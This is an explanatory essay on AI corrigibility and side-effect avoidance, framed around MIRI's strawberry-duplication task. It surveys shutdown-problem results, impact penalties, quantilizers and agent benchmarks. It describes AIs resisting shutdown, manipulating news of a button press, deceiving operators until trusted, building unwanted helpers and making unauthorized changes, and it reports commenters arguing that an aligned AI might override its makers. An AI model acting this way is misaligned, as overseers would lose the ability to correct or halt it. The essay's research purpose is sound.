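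The AI also acts as if the button will never be pressed, which leads to what the paper calls managing the news. In the paper's example, the AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so if it only watches the toss, it expects 5 points on average. But the AI could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only if the coin has landed heads, so the formula gives building the arm a value of 10. An AI that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it was unlucky, so that the programmers would press the button.

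Soares and colleagues thought a different way of handling hypothetical events might fix this second fault. They were less hopeful about the first, since compensating the AI is the point of the technique. They also admitted to assuming a definition of safe shutdown, which is hard to give for the same reason that it is hard to say what "do nothing else" means. If an AI is halfway through a construction project, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, but taking everything apart might require the AI to run for several more days.

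The paper didn't prove that corrigibility is impossible. It left the shutdown problem open, having found no utility function that met all five conditions.

### Making the AI unsure of its goal

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell offered a more hopeful answer in 2017 with a model called the off-switch game. The AI in this model wants what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. If the person reaches for the switch, this is evidence that continuing would be bad by the AI's own standards, so the AI has a reason not to disable the switch.

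An AI has less reason to accept correction as it becomes more confident in its plan, whether or not that confidence is justified. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI gives its plan a probability *p* of being good, that a good plan is worth 1 and a bad one −1, and that stopping is worth 0. Ignoring the person is then worth 2*p* − 1. Letting the person decide is worth *p* − *q*, where *q* is the chance that the person judges wrongly, so deferring is better whenever *q* is less than 1 − *p*. An AI that is 60% sure of its plan should defer to anyone who is wrong less than 40% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time.

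There are other gaps. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that an AI with another source of information about its goal might disable the switch, learn more, and only then decide whether to stop. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that if the designers have misdescribed the range of things a person might want, the AI can violate each of the paper's conditions for corrigibility. This matters because a shutdown button is meant for cases in which the designers have made a mistake. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the AI each know things that the other doesn't, and giving either of them more information can increase or reduce the AI's deference.

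With this approach, an AI doing the strawberry task would stop when ordered to because it takes the order as good evidence that stopping is best. That might be enough while the AI is still learning what its operators mean by "nothing else". It gives much less protection if the AI is confidently wrong.

### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley tried to find out which assumptions make the shutdown problem hard. Thornley proved three theorems that apply to more agents than the 2015 results, which covered only agents that maximize expected utility.

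The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what will happen with the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what will happen with the button pressed. Several of the proof's six conditions seem necessary for any competent agent, such as thinking one step ahead and preferring better odds of getting what it wants. Another is that the agent doesn't object to tampering with the button in itself.

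This result doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem suggests that a useful agent will seldom lack one. Thornley imagines an agent that might discover from zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer for any length of life. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal, it can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs. In the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed.

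The third theorem shows that a patient agent, meaning one willing to accept less now for more later, will sometimes give up part of its goal now to control the button later, and that a more patient agent will give up more. Growing strawberries takes patience, so an AI that meets the theorem's conditions could not be both good at the task and safely indifferent to the button.

Thorstad replies that the theorems leave out how a request to stop can change what an agent prefers. His dog prefers to eat disgusting things it finds, but drops them when told to. An AI could likewise prefer to keep running but also prefer to obey a request to shut down, especially since the request suggests that something is wrong. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. He doubted that anyone could be confident that the dislike was strong and general enough, given how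 little developers understand about what happens inside their systems. Thorstad thinks this worry matters only if the AI is already inclined to cause a catastrophe and to ignore people who object. The dog example shows that commands can change preferences, but a dog's owner can also take the thing out of its mouth, and Thornley's theorems are about agents powerful enough to prevent people from stopping them by force.

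The theorems are mainly useful for showing which assumptions a designer might drop, and Thornley chose to drop completeness. In his later proposal, the agent has preferences only between lives of the same length. It might prefer ten strawberries to five when both lives last a week, but it has no preference between a week-long life and a year-long one, however many strawberries it would make in either. If it meets some further conditions, it will never give up anything to change the odds of an early shutdown. The agent can still be reckless, because it ignores how its actions affect the probability of shutdown. For example, it might steal money even if that makes people very likely to shut it down.

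Carissa Cullen and colleagues have tested the idea on simple agents that move around a grid collecting coins and can press a button to make the game longer. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to be almost completely neutral about the length of the game while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length. He objects that this neutrality makes the agents give up too many coins. If pressing the button extends the game from two moves to five, a neutral agent will choose the short game about half the time, however many coins it could collect in the long one.

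*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with uncertainty about what humans want. It models shutdown as a game in which the AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences, and it requires the AI's preferences about outcomes and its preferences about the shutdown instruction to be independent of each other.

An AI neutral in Thornley's sense would let its operators switch it off once the strawberries were on the plate. But the proposal would not prevent it from building guards and helpers before then, because these can raise its chance of success without changing how long it expects to run.

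### Ranking safety first, or wanting nothing else

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general result about agents that can't observe everything around them and can choose to shut down, rewire, or do something catastrophic. No single reward added up over time can meet all five of the 2015 conditions in every environment of this type. The paper proposes keeping several rewards in strict order instead, so that the agent considers the reward for its task only after satisfying the rewards for safety. Better strawberries could then never outweigh a safety rule, whereas they can when extra effort only reduces the agent's reward. But designers would still have to turn "do nothing else" into one of those rules.

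*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts a goal the designers have already chosen into one under which the AI accepts updates. The resulting goal meets four of the five conditions, and an extension handles the condition about new agents, which utility indifference failed to meet. The method relies on the original goal to ensure that shutting down does no harm and that people know enough to ask for it at the right time. The method would therefore help make a strawberry-making AI stop on request if the original goal already covered what the AI leaves behind.

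Other researchers propose giving the AI the goal of being shut down. The AI would press its own off button as soon as it could, so its makers would have to keep the button out of reach until it had produced the strawberries. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) see this goal as a useful tripwire, because an AI that learned to escape human control would use that ability to shut itself down. The 2015 paper warned that such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it seems.

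*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) sets out what a proof of safety along these lines would have to assume. Before gaining any dangerous ability, the AI must pass through a weaker stage at which it can already break out of an inner sandbox and reach the shutdown button. It must really want to press the button, and the developers must treat the shutdown as a warning instead of going on to build a stronger system. If all this held, the AI itself would certainly do nothing else, but any machinery it had already set running might not stop.

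Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal. Soares and colleagues had noticed that pursuing a normal goal conflicts with spending effort to keep the AI's creations under control. Harms's proposal avoids this conflict by giving the AI no normal goal. The AI makes strawberries because its operators asked for them, and it tries to keep the whole operation, including any helpers it creates, easy for them to halt. Harms also hopes that an AI that was only roughly corrigible would help its makers find and correct its remaining faults. If he is right, developers wouldn't have to define "nothing else" in advance, because they could correct the AI's idea of it over time. He has not proved that training can produce such an AI, and some of his colleagues argue that corrigibility conflicts with pursuing goals capably.

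*The Veto Variable* conjectures that trained systems will usually treat their goals as settled, which would remove their reason to defer in the off-switch game. It also grants that, as Christiano argues, training may be able to make corrigibility stable by rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown. The conjecture holds only if deference learned this way fails to carry over to unfamiliar situations. A first attempt at the strawberry task would be such a situation, because the makers could have rehearsed it only with weaker systems or easier jobs.

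## Can an AI be made to avoid side effects?

An AI that accepts shutdown can still do a lot of damage before anyone tells it to stop. Its makers therefore also need it to make the strawberries without side effects, meaning changes that the task didn't require. A list of forbidden changes would never be complete, and a capable AI might find a convenient plan that the list didn't rule out. Researchers have instead looked for a general way to discourage large changes, usually an impact penalty, hoping that "large" will be easier to define than "harmful".

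### Compared with what, and by how much?

A penalty of this sort needs a baseline, which is the state of the world to compare with, and a measure of how far the actual world has moved from it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treated these as separate choices. At each step their agent receives

task reward − *β* × distance from the baseline,

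where *β* sets how much impact matters. Suppose a robot could save a few seconds by walking through a vase, and another robot has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both kinds of damage are irreversible. With a suitable *β*, the saved seconds aren't worth the penalty for the vase, but the omelette is worth the penalty for the eggs. The designers never have to label either breakage as intended or unintended.

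No baseline and measure can sensibly give the strawberry task an impact of zero, since the work itself uses materials and energy. Armstrong and Levinstein point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) that, from a physical point of view, everything an AI does or fails to do changes the future, and the changes compound. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as high impact, because many small things could have swung such a close election. They care about changes that somebody could have predicted from knowing that the AI was running.

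Even by that standard, the strawberries would have a large impact. Two strawberries that match cell for cell would prove that a new technology exists, and anyone could predict that biologists, companies and governments would want it.

### Comparing with a world where the AI never ran

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI the utility function

*U* = *u* − *μR*.

Here *u* is the score for the task, *R* is the penalty for impact, and *μ* is the weight on the penalty. They put an upper limit on *u* but none on *R*, so that the AI can't make up for an enormous impact by doing the task extremely well. Their baseline is the world in which the AI never turned on. To make that world possible, the designers send the start signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing.

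One way to measure *R* is to describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If *X* means that the signal got through and *V* is a possible set of values for all the variables, then

*R* = max |P(*V* given *X*) − P(*V* given not *X*)|,

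which is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any set of values. Nobody has to measure the variables, since the AI works from its own estimates. The idea is that an AI couldn't gain much power without disturbing many of them at once.

Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments, and they acknowledged that *μ* is hard to set. Designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But they might lower it a million times without any effect, then skip the safe range on the next step and make the AI dangerous. There may also be no safe range, because news that the AI had done anything might affect economic policy and the future of AI development. In that case, the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact.

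One remedy is to exempt the AI's output from the penalty, but then the penalty does nothing to make the output safe. A more careful version works for choosing stocks. The AI recommends one stock out of a thousand when it is on, and a random process picks one when it is off. The designers compare the world in which the AI's pick beats the others with the world in which a random pick does. A random pick has a one in 1,000 chance of beating the others, so the AI only raises the odds of something that could have happened without it.

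This works because the lucky world isn't very strange. But in the strawberry task, a random recipe would almost never produce two matching strawberries, and a world in which one did would be too strange to use as a standard of normality.

Their other remedy is to split the task between AIs. In their example, two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, and each calculates one coordinate on the assumption that the other AI is off. Neither expects to deflect the asteroid, so neither expects to have a large impact. The scheme fails if the AIs can observe each other, as machines sharing a strawberry laboratory presumably could.

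### Keeping other states within reach

Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind tested penalties in gridworlds, small games in which an agent moves between squares. They scored the agent's behavior from 0, for the unsafe outcome each game was designed to reveal, to 1, for the best possible result.

An obvious measure of impact is whether the agent can still return to the baseline, but this treats breaking one vase the same as breaking a hundred. In one game, the agent has to push a box out of its way and can't fully restore the original position whichever way it pushes. Agents using this measure took the shortest route, which jammed the box into a corner, and scored 0.

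The proposed replacement, relative reachability, counts how much harder it has become to reach every other state:

*d* = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0).

The sum runs over all *N* states *s* of the game. *R*(*x*; *s*) is 1 if the agent is already in *s*, 0 if it can never get there from *x*, and between 0 and 1 if getting there takes steps. A box in a corner puts many more states out of reach than a box in the open, so agents using this measure took the longer, safer route and scored close to 1.

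Using a good measure of side effects did not help when the baseline was wrong. In a second game, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Agents that used relative reachability with the starting state as their baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the person could not have uneaten it. They scored 0, whereas an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

In a third game, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, it contains a broken vase. Some agents rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. They also scored 0, compared with 0.98 with no penalty. A badly chosen penalty can evidently lead an agent to do harm it would otherwise have had no reason to do.

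The best results came from comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, a baseline called stepwise inaction. The agent then receives only one penalty for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. With this baseline, relative reachability did well in all three games.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step also has weaknesses. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase may break several steps later, when doing nothing would no longer save it. The agent therefore has to simulate the later consequences of each action before taking it. Doing nothing also isn't always harmless. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent would get no extra penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway.

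The exact calculation compares every pair of states and needs a simulator of the environment. Krakovna and colleagues say this is not tractable for anything more complex than a gridworld.

### Attainable utility preservation

A related method looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalized any action that changed how well it could pursue them. They called this attainable utility preservation (AUP). The agent's reward for action *a* in state *s* is

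*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, nothing)| / Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, nothing).

*R* is the ordinary task reward, *λ* is the weight on the penalty, and *Qᵢ* is how much of auxiliary goal *i* the agent could achieve from then on. The denominator only puts the penalty on a standard scale.

The reasoning is that goals overlap. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, and one of these may be the goal the designers should have specified but didn't. An agent that stays able to achieve many goals will probably stay able to achieve the right one, even if nobody has told it what that is. These experiments used random auxiliary goals, thirty in the standard setting, though five were enough.

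The penalty applies to gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more of almost any goal than one that is about to be shut off, so it incurs a penalty for disabling the switch. In principle, a strawberry-making AI would also be penalized for buying a data center it didn't need.

Turner and colleagues compared several versions in five gridworlds.

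| Game | Side effect to avoid | Versions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | No penalty |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | No penalty |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | No penalty; relative reachability; AUP without a model of the game; AUP compared with the starting state; AUP counting only losses |
| Offset | Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Relative reachability; AUP compared with never acting |
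| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | AUP compared with the starting state |

The full version of AUP passed all five tests. Turner and colleagues thought relative reachability would also have passed with the same baseline and a penalty for gains, so the table is better evidence for those two choices than for AUP over relative reachability.

The full version had a perfect model of each game and looked nine steps ahead. Without a model, the agent compared only the immediate results of disabling the switch and doing nothing, and it was still running after either one. For an auxiliary goal that gives one point for every step the agent stays on, the penalty for disabling the switch at the paper's settings should have been 250 points before scaling, but it was only 1.

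*λ* could also be too high. When it was above 1, the agent never reached its destination. Arriving ended the game, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, and the penalty for this was always larger than the reward.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a suite of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. An agent can disturb a pattern just by walking near it. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) ran AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. They derived this goal from a neural network trained to compress what the agent saw while moving at random. They counted any disturbance to green cells, which the task reward ignored, as a side effect.

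| Task | Side effects as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These results are impressive for a method with no explicit goal of protecting green cells. But more than a quarter of the damage remained even in the best case, and this comparison tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. When Turner and colleagues increased the penalties on the first task, the agents became more cautious, and at the heaviest penalties they stopped moving.

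### What a penalty might do to the strawberries

Suppose a strawberry-making AI earns its full reward at one o'clock but is still penalized afterward for every difference from a world where it never ran. That world contains no matching strawberries and no method for making them, so the AI now has a reason to destroy both, and perhaps to stop the people who saw them from talking. If the task were a pivotal act, the same penalty would give the AI a reason to bring back the danger it had just removed.

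Forbidding the AI to undo anything would also be a mistake, because its makers want it to switch off the equipment and dispose of leftover cell cultures. Stepwise inaction removes the incentive to undo the task, but it also removes much of the incentive to clean up. To tell cleaning up from sabotage, the AI would need to know which changes people wanted.

If the penalty is based on how much the world has changed since the AI started, a powerful AI could reduce it by stopping fruit from rotting, staff from going home and other laboratories from making discoveries. This is what the agent did with the sushi, on a larger scale. Comparing with a world where the AI never ran avoids the simplest version of this problem. But Armstrong and Levinstein admit that an AI in control of the world could set their billions of variables to whatever values it liked, so the penalty has to deter the AI before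 it gains that control.

Helpers are harder to deal with. Once built, a helper will go on working even if the AI does nothing more, so stepwise inaction counts whatever the helper does as part of the baseline. The AI therefore has to predict everything the helper will ever do and be penalized for it at the time of building. In the gridworlds, agents that looked nine steps ahead would have missed a helper that waited until the tenth step to act. AUP also measures only what the AI itself could achieve, so a helper might become very powerful and then hold the AI back just enough to keep that measure steady.

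Low-impact AIs could together cause a large change, even by accident, if each made a small change and these added up. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another's existence. They call this a patch for one problem and say that others may remain.

### Quantilizers

With an impact penalty, the AI still searches for the highest possible score, so it will tend to find whatever the measure has missed. MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed limiting the search. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

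Her alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the things a competent person might do in the same position. It ranks the actions by how well they would achieve the goal, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact formula. Leaving out ties, it is

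*Q*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*q* if *x* is in the best fraction, and 0 otherwise,

where *P*(*x*) is the trusted probability of action *x* and *Q*(*x*) is the quantilizer's. With *q* = 1 the quantilizer simply imitates the trusted distribution, and as *q* shrinks it approaches a maximizer.

No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. So if *c*(*x*) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

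expected harm = Σ *Q*(*x*)*c*(*x*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *P*(*x*)*c*(*x*).

The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the trusted level. The designers don't need to know what *c* is, so the bound covers harms that nobody has imagined. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who takes an apple at random will almost certainly get a good one, but someone who searches for the most extreme apple might not.

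For an ordinary job, the bound can be reassuring. Suppose one trusted action in a million leads to disaster and the designers set *q* at 0.01. The quantilizer then picks from the best 1% of actions, and the chance of disaster is at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose only one trusted plan in a billion would produce matching strawberries. With *q* at 0.01, the quantilizer has at most a one in ten million chance of choosing a plan that works. To have a good chance of success, the designers must reduce *q* to about one in a billion. The upper limit on the chance of disaster is then 0.000001/0.000000001, or 1,000, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. To restore a limit of one in 10,000, they would need a trusted distribution in which only one plan in ten trillion was disastrous, and they could hardly check that.

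A useless bound doesn't mean that disaster is likely. If the plans that work were no more dangerous than the rest, the risk would still be about one in a million. But they are probably more dangerous, because they all involve powerful new biotechnology. Picking the best plan in a billion is also roughly what a maximizer would do if it had a billion random plans to choose from, and quantilizers were supposed to avoid that sort of search.

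Breaking the job into familiar steps doesn't make the bound useful. If the AI makes ten choices in a row with *q* = 0.01 each time, a harmful sequence can become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution.

*Embedded Agency* also asks where trusted distributions would come from. Human examples are an obvious source for driving or answering letters, but no human has made two identical strawberries. Quantilizers are therefore most useful for jobs that people already do fairly well. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is doubtful about weaker optimization in general, because weakening optimization restricts all of an agent's planning, good and bad. The paper does not expect the safety to be worth the lost performance.

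### Limiting what the AI can do or know

The AI's makers could leave out abilities it doesn't need, as MIRI recommended for a minimal aligned AGI, instead of changing how it chooses. An AI that makes strawberries needs cell biology, but it has no obvious use for military strategy or human psychology.

*Limited AGI* (Yudkowsky 2017) explains why it is difficult to make an AGI capable in one domain but not in another. An AGI's abilities to think about cars and about planes come from something more general, not from separate modules, so its makers can't build one well and the other badly. An AI that can work out from data how thousands of kinds of molecule interact in a cell may well be able to work out how the people in its laboratory interact. More ability is also useful for nearly every subproblem, so there are many places where the makers would have to stop the AI from acquiring it.

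The most developed proposal of this type is behaviorism, in which the AI is not allowed to model other minds in more detail than its makers have approved. The genie that designs a brain scanner without simulating human thought is an example. An AI that can't predict how its operators will react would find it much harder to deceive or manipulate them, but it would also have trouble predicting what they would object to. If Christiano is right that avoiding unwanted effects takes a fairly good understanding of what people consider harmful, a behaviorist genie would be poorly equipped to follow the instruction "do nothing else". It would have to rely on an impact measure that doesn't refer to people's wishes.

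Language models are a bad starting point for a behaviorist genie, since they learn by predicting what people write.

It may be easier to limit how far ahead an AI learns to plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes work by Farquhar and colleagues, who trained language-model agents without rewarding them for results beyond a short horizon. Instead, an overseer considered the longer term when deciding which actions to approve. The agents avoided reward hacks (unintended ways of scoring well) that took several steps to set up. For the strawberry task, the overseer would have to judge whether each step was wise in a field of biology that doesn't exist yet.

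### Side effects in language-model agents

Recent experiments have moved from gridworlds to agents that use software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed exactly which changes the user had authorized, and a program compared these with the changes the agent made. In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage. If the agent also comments on the company's internal ticket about the outage, that counts as a side effect.

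The agents achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorized change in 15.2%. The rate of unauthorized changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Many of the violations came from ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The agents were told to ask in such cases but went ahead without asking 38.8% of the time. Even when the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

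Caution also had a drawback in a smaller study of 115 tasks. A policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP's penalty to language-model agents that fix code and play text games. They kept violations close to a chosen rate by making the agent more cautious after each one. This method assumes that people can notice a violation and survive it.

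None of these experiments required an agent to invent a technology, and there seems to be no published test of an impact penalty or a quantilizer on a task that does. Such a test would be difficult to design, partly because nobody knows how to make the strawberries or which changes to authorize in advance. The office benchmark's researchers could list the authorized changes because they already knew how to reply to an email. The AI could propose a list and ask for approval, but its makers would have to judge the list without understanding the method.

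## Does the strawberry task ask for the right thing?

No known method would reliably get an AI to complete the strawberry task. How worrying that is depends on what the task measures, and several commenters on Soares's 2022 post doubted that it measures the right thing.

People on both sides tend to conflate three claims. The first is that a team that can get an AI to pass has shown it can align a powerful AI. The second is that humanity won't survive the arrival of AGI unless somebody can build an AI that would pass. The third is that the task is about as hard as a pivotal act. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, the first could be true and the second false, just as lapping a racetrack at 150 miles an hour shows that someone can handle a car, even though most people who can't do it still drive to work safely.

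Yudkowsky's remark that the strawberries are 90% or more of the work and most of what Soares wrote about the task are about evidence. Neither seems to have claimed that survival requires a perfect pass. Yudkowsky's standard in *AGI Ruin* is a powerful AGI that carries out a pivotal feat of superhuman engineering, and Soares, like him, calls an AGI safe if it has a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. An AI that did its job and then put up a fence nobody wanted would fail the strawberry task but could easily meet that standard.

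Others think the standard is too low to count as solving alignment. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* is about how to solve the whole problem, so it declines to use a definition based on doing something impressive with a strawberry with less than a 50% chance of killing everyone. Safe access to one minimal ability, which people would then use to make the world safer, is only part of the whole problem.

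### An aligned AI might refuse to stand by

The most persistent critic in the comments suspected that even an aligned AI would fail the task, because it would care about people but have to do nothing while 1.8 of them died every second and the world moved closer to disaster from some other AI. More than a million people would die in the first week, and an AI able to invent the biotechnology for the strawberries could presumably save many of them. The critic added that the AI seemingly could not have any drive to preserve itself either.

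This is a fair point about a sovereign, which shouldn't sit idle after making the strawberries while people die. Its makers should be glad if it goes on to save lives. But the task is meant for a genie, whose users are responsible for deciding what to do about the deaths and can give it a medical task next.

Caring about people needn't lead to disobedience either. A cooperative AI might accept that its makers have good reasons to test its restraint before they let it loose on medicine. (Strictly, it couldn't even urge them to hurry.)

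But an AI with bad aims could also sit still because passing the test would get it something it wants. An AI that was only waiting for its makers to trust it would look the same from outside as a corrigible one. Soares expects a capable AGI to deceive its operators when that is useful. So a single pass would be much weaker evidence of alignment than knowing why the AI passed. The problem is worse because nobody has said how long the AI must go on doing nothing.

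The critic concluded that if an aligned AI can fail the strawberry task, building an AI that passes might be harder than building one aligned enough for people to survive. That is possible, but to establish that it is likely, someone would have to show that an AI that cares about people is easier to build than one that stops when the task is done.

Another commenter, who is working on a mathematical theory of how an AI could learn its user's preferences, holds a similar view. Unlike MIRI, this commenter expects corrigibility to be harder to instill than preferences, because corrigibility isn't a very natural property and people can't define it clearly even in informal terms. In the proposed design, the AI infers what its user wants only from what the user did before the AI existed, so it can't make its job easier by manipulating the user. The theory is unfinished, and one open problem is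 how to stop the AI from taking seriously the idea that a powerful, inhuman creator is simulating its world. If the design worked, it might produce an AI that helped everyone but failed the strawberry task for the reason the first critic gave.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives a different reason to doubt that survival depends on the task. The essay responds in part to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and argues that people don't need to build AIs whose long-term goals they would be happy to see pursued to the extreme. This is compatible with MIRI's preference for genies. But the essay expresses less concern than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially about AIs of intermediate ability, which it considers the most important for using AI to make AI safer. If these AIs can do enough of the safety work, nobody has to align a strawberry-making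 AI without their help. Yudkowsky had rejected a similar plan when Ngo suggested it.

### Would it stop at two?

The critic who raised the deaths also thinks that duplicating a strawberry is a very unnatural goal. Even someone with a deep understanding of human motivation would find it hard to raise a child to care about that and little else. The critic thinks human values grow through reinforcement learning, in which a brain or program becomes more inclined to do whatever has brought it rewards. He or she expects trained AIs to acquire their values in a similar way.

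Suppose a network learns to get out of mazes. It first learns a rule of thumb, such as heading for the red exit when it is near. Later it also learns to plan. When the exit is close, it searches every route four moves ahead, and falls back on the rule of thumb if the search fails. This planning starts whenever the agent is in the right sort of situation, so an agent that has solved one maze is ready to solve another. The critic expects most trained goals to work like this. An AI that had bred one puppy would start planning a second, and would notice that it couldn't do so if someone switched it off. An AI that had made two strawberries would also be drawn to make more.

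This objection to the test is odd because it largely restates MIRI's point. If training tends to produce motives that are never satisfied, a developer who needs an AI to do one large thing and stop is in serious trouble. A team that got its AI to stop would have overcome that tendency, so a pass would be stronger evidence.

The critic objected that the strawberry task directs researchers' attention to the wrong goal. Alignment might be far harder for some goals than for others, and the critic thought it would be much easier to build an AGI that makes lots of dogs. People do come to care about dogs, so there is at least one known way for a mind to acquire that concern. Building an AI that makes two strawberries and stops may be much harder than aligning an AI for a pivotal act.

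*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* sketches how training might produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. A note added in December 2022 similarly distinguishes this from producing an AI that ends up optimizing a single quantity, a goal the note calls "extremely hard and anti-natural". In the sketch, the AI comes to value diamonds early in training, still values them when it becomes smart enough to manage changes in its own values, and then takes over the world.

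A goal can evidently be natural for a trained mind and still be disastrous for everyone else. An AI that keeps making dogs or diamonds is no use to people who want it to do one job and then stop. The critic may hope that training could produce concern for people in the same way, but an AI with that concern would be a sovereign, and its makers would have to get its values right.

An AI could also make strawberries without valuing them. Builders who finish a house don't usually start another one next door, because they built the first for pay and have other things to do. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope takes a similar view. According to a summary of his argument, he thinks strawberry duplication isn't very hard in principle, but that developers would have to start with an AI that has more general goals and then modify it to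 aim at strawberries.

If the AI's general goal were to do what its operators asked, it would also act on that goal repeatedly, but it would need a new request each time. It would have no reason to make a third strawberry, although it might try to get people to give it more instructions. The AI's behavior therefore depends heavily on which motive training produces, and that is hard to predict. In a discussion of the diamond sketch, one reader thought that an agent rewarded for approaching diamonds would mostly want to be near them and might never think of making any.

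### What happens in the stadium

Another commenter found the task confusing, partly because no AI could literally do nothing else while making the strawberries. This commenter also doubted that "identical on the cellular level" was scientifically exact.

Someone defending the task replied that "nothing else" mainly means the AI doesn't steer the large-scale state of the world or have a big direct effect on it. People could put plenty of supplies in a room, or in a football stadium if necessary, and have the AI work with those. Indirect effects would count against the AI only if it was deliberately using them to steer the world.

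The defender's reading is much more workable than a literal one, but it doesn't specify what baseline to use in deciding that an effect is big. It also makes the result depend on the AI's intentions. Suppose news of the strawberries gets out and transforms biology. On this reading, the AI fails if it was trying to cause that and passes otherwise. Nobody could determine the AI's intention from the strawberries, or even from a full list of what changed.

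The stadium reading is also more lenient than Yudkowsky's examples. He counted giant fortresses around the plate as a failure, but a modest fortress inside the stadium would leave the outside world unchanged. Somebody else has suggested giving the AI a budget, since any honest attempt will involve collecting resources and running experiments. A tight enough budget would rule out the fortress. But nobody knows how many resources it takes to invent the biotechnology, and a generous budget would allow guards and helpers.

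The confused commenter preferred a test named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a simple robot goes into a random home and makes coffee with whatever it finds there. People could easily check whether the robot had affected anything outside the home. The commenter also argued that if Yudkowsky is right about how difficult alignment is, this test should be just as difficult to pass consistently.

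The defender answered that a person could fit the robot with a camera and steer it by remote control. People can understand, watch and do the job themselves, so it doesn't require an AI smart enough to be dangerous. This refutes the claim that the two tests should be equally hard, since MIRI's argument is about what happens when the AI is more capable than its makers. But people could already score the coffee test, whereas two honest judges might disagree about whether an AI had passed the strawberry task.

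That weakens the task as evidence. It matters much less to the question of survival, because a developer attempting a pivotal act would have to decide which side effects to accept even if the strawberry task had never been proposed.

The defender also said that the task resembles the most promising pivotal acts in both kind and difficulty, but didn't name the acts or give an argument. This comparison also depends on the boundary. If "nothing else" is strict, the strawberry task may be harder than a pivotal act, because the act's users could accept some unwanted changes. If it allows anything that stays inside a stadium, the task may well be easier, since some pivotal acts couldn't be confined to one.

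### Strawberries without a powerful AI

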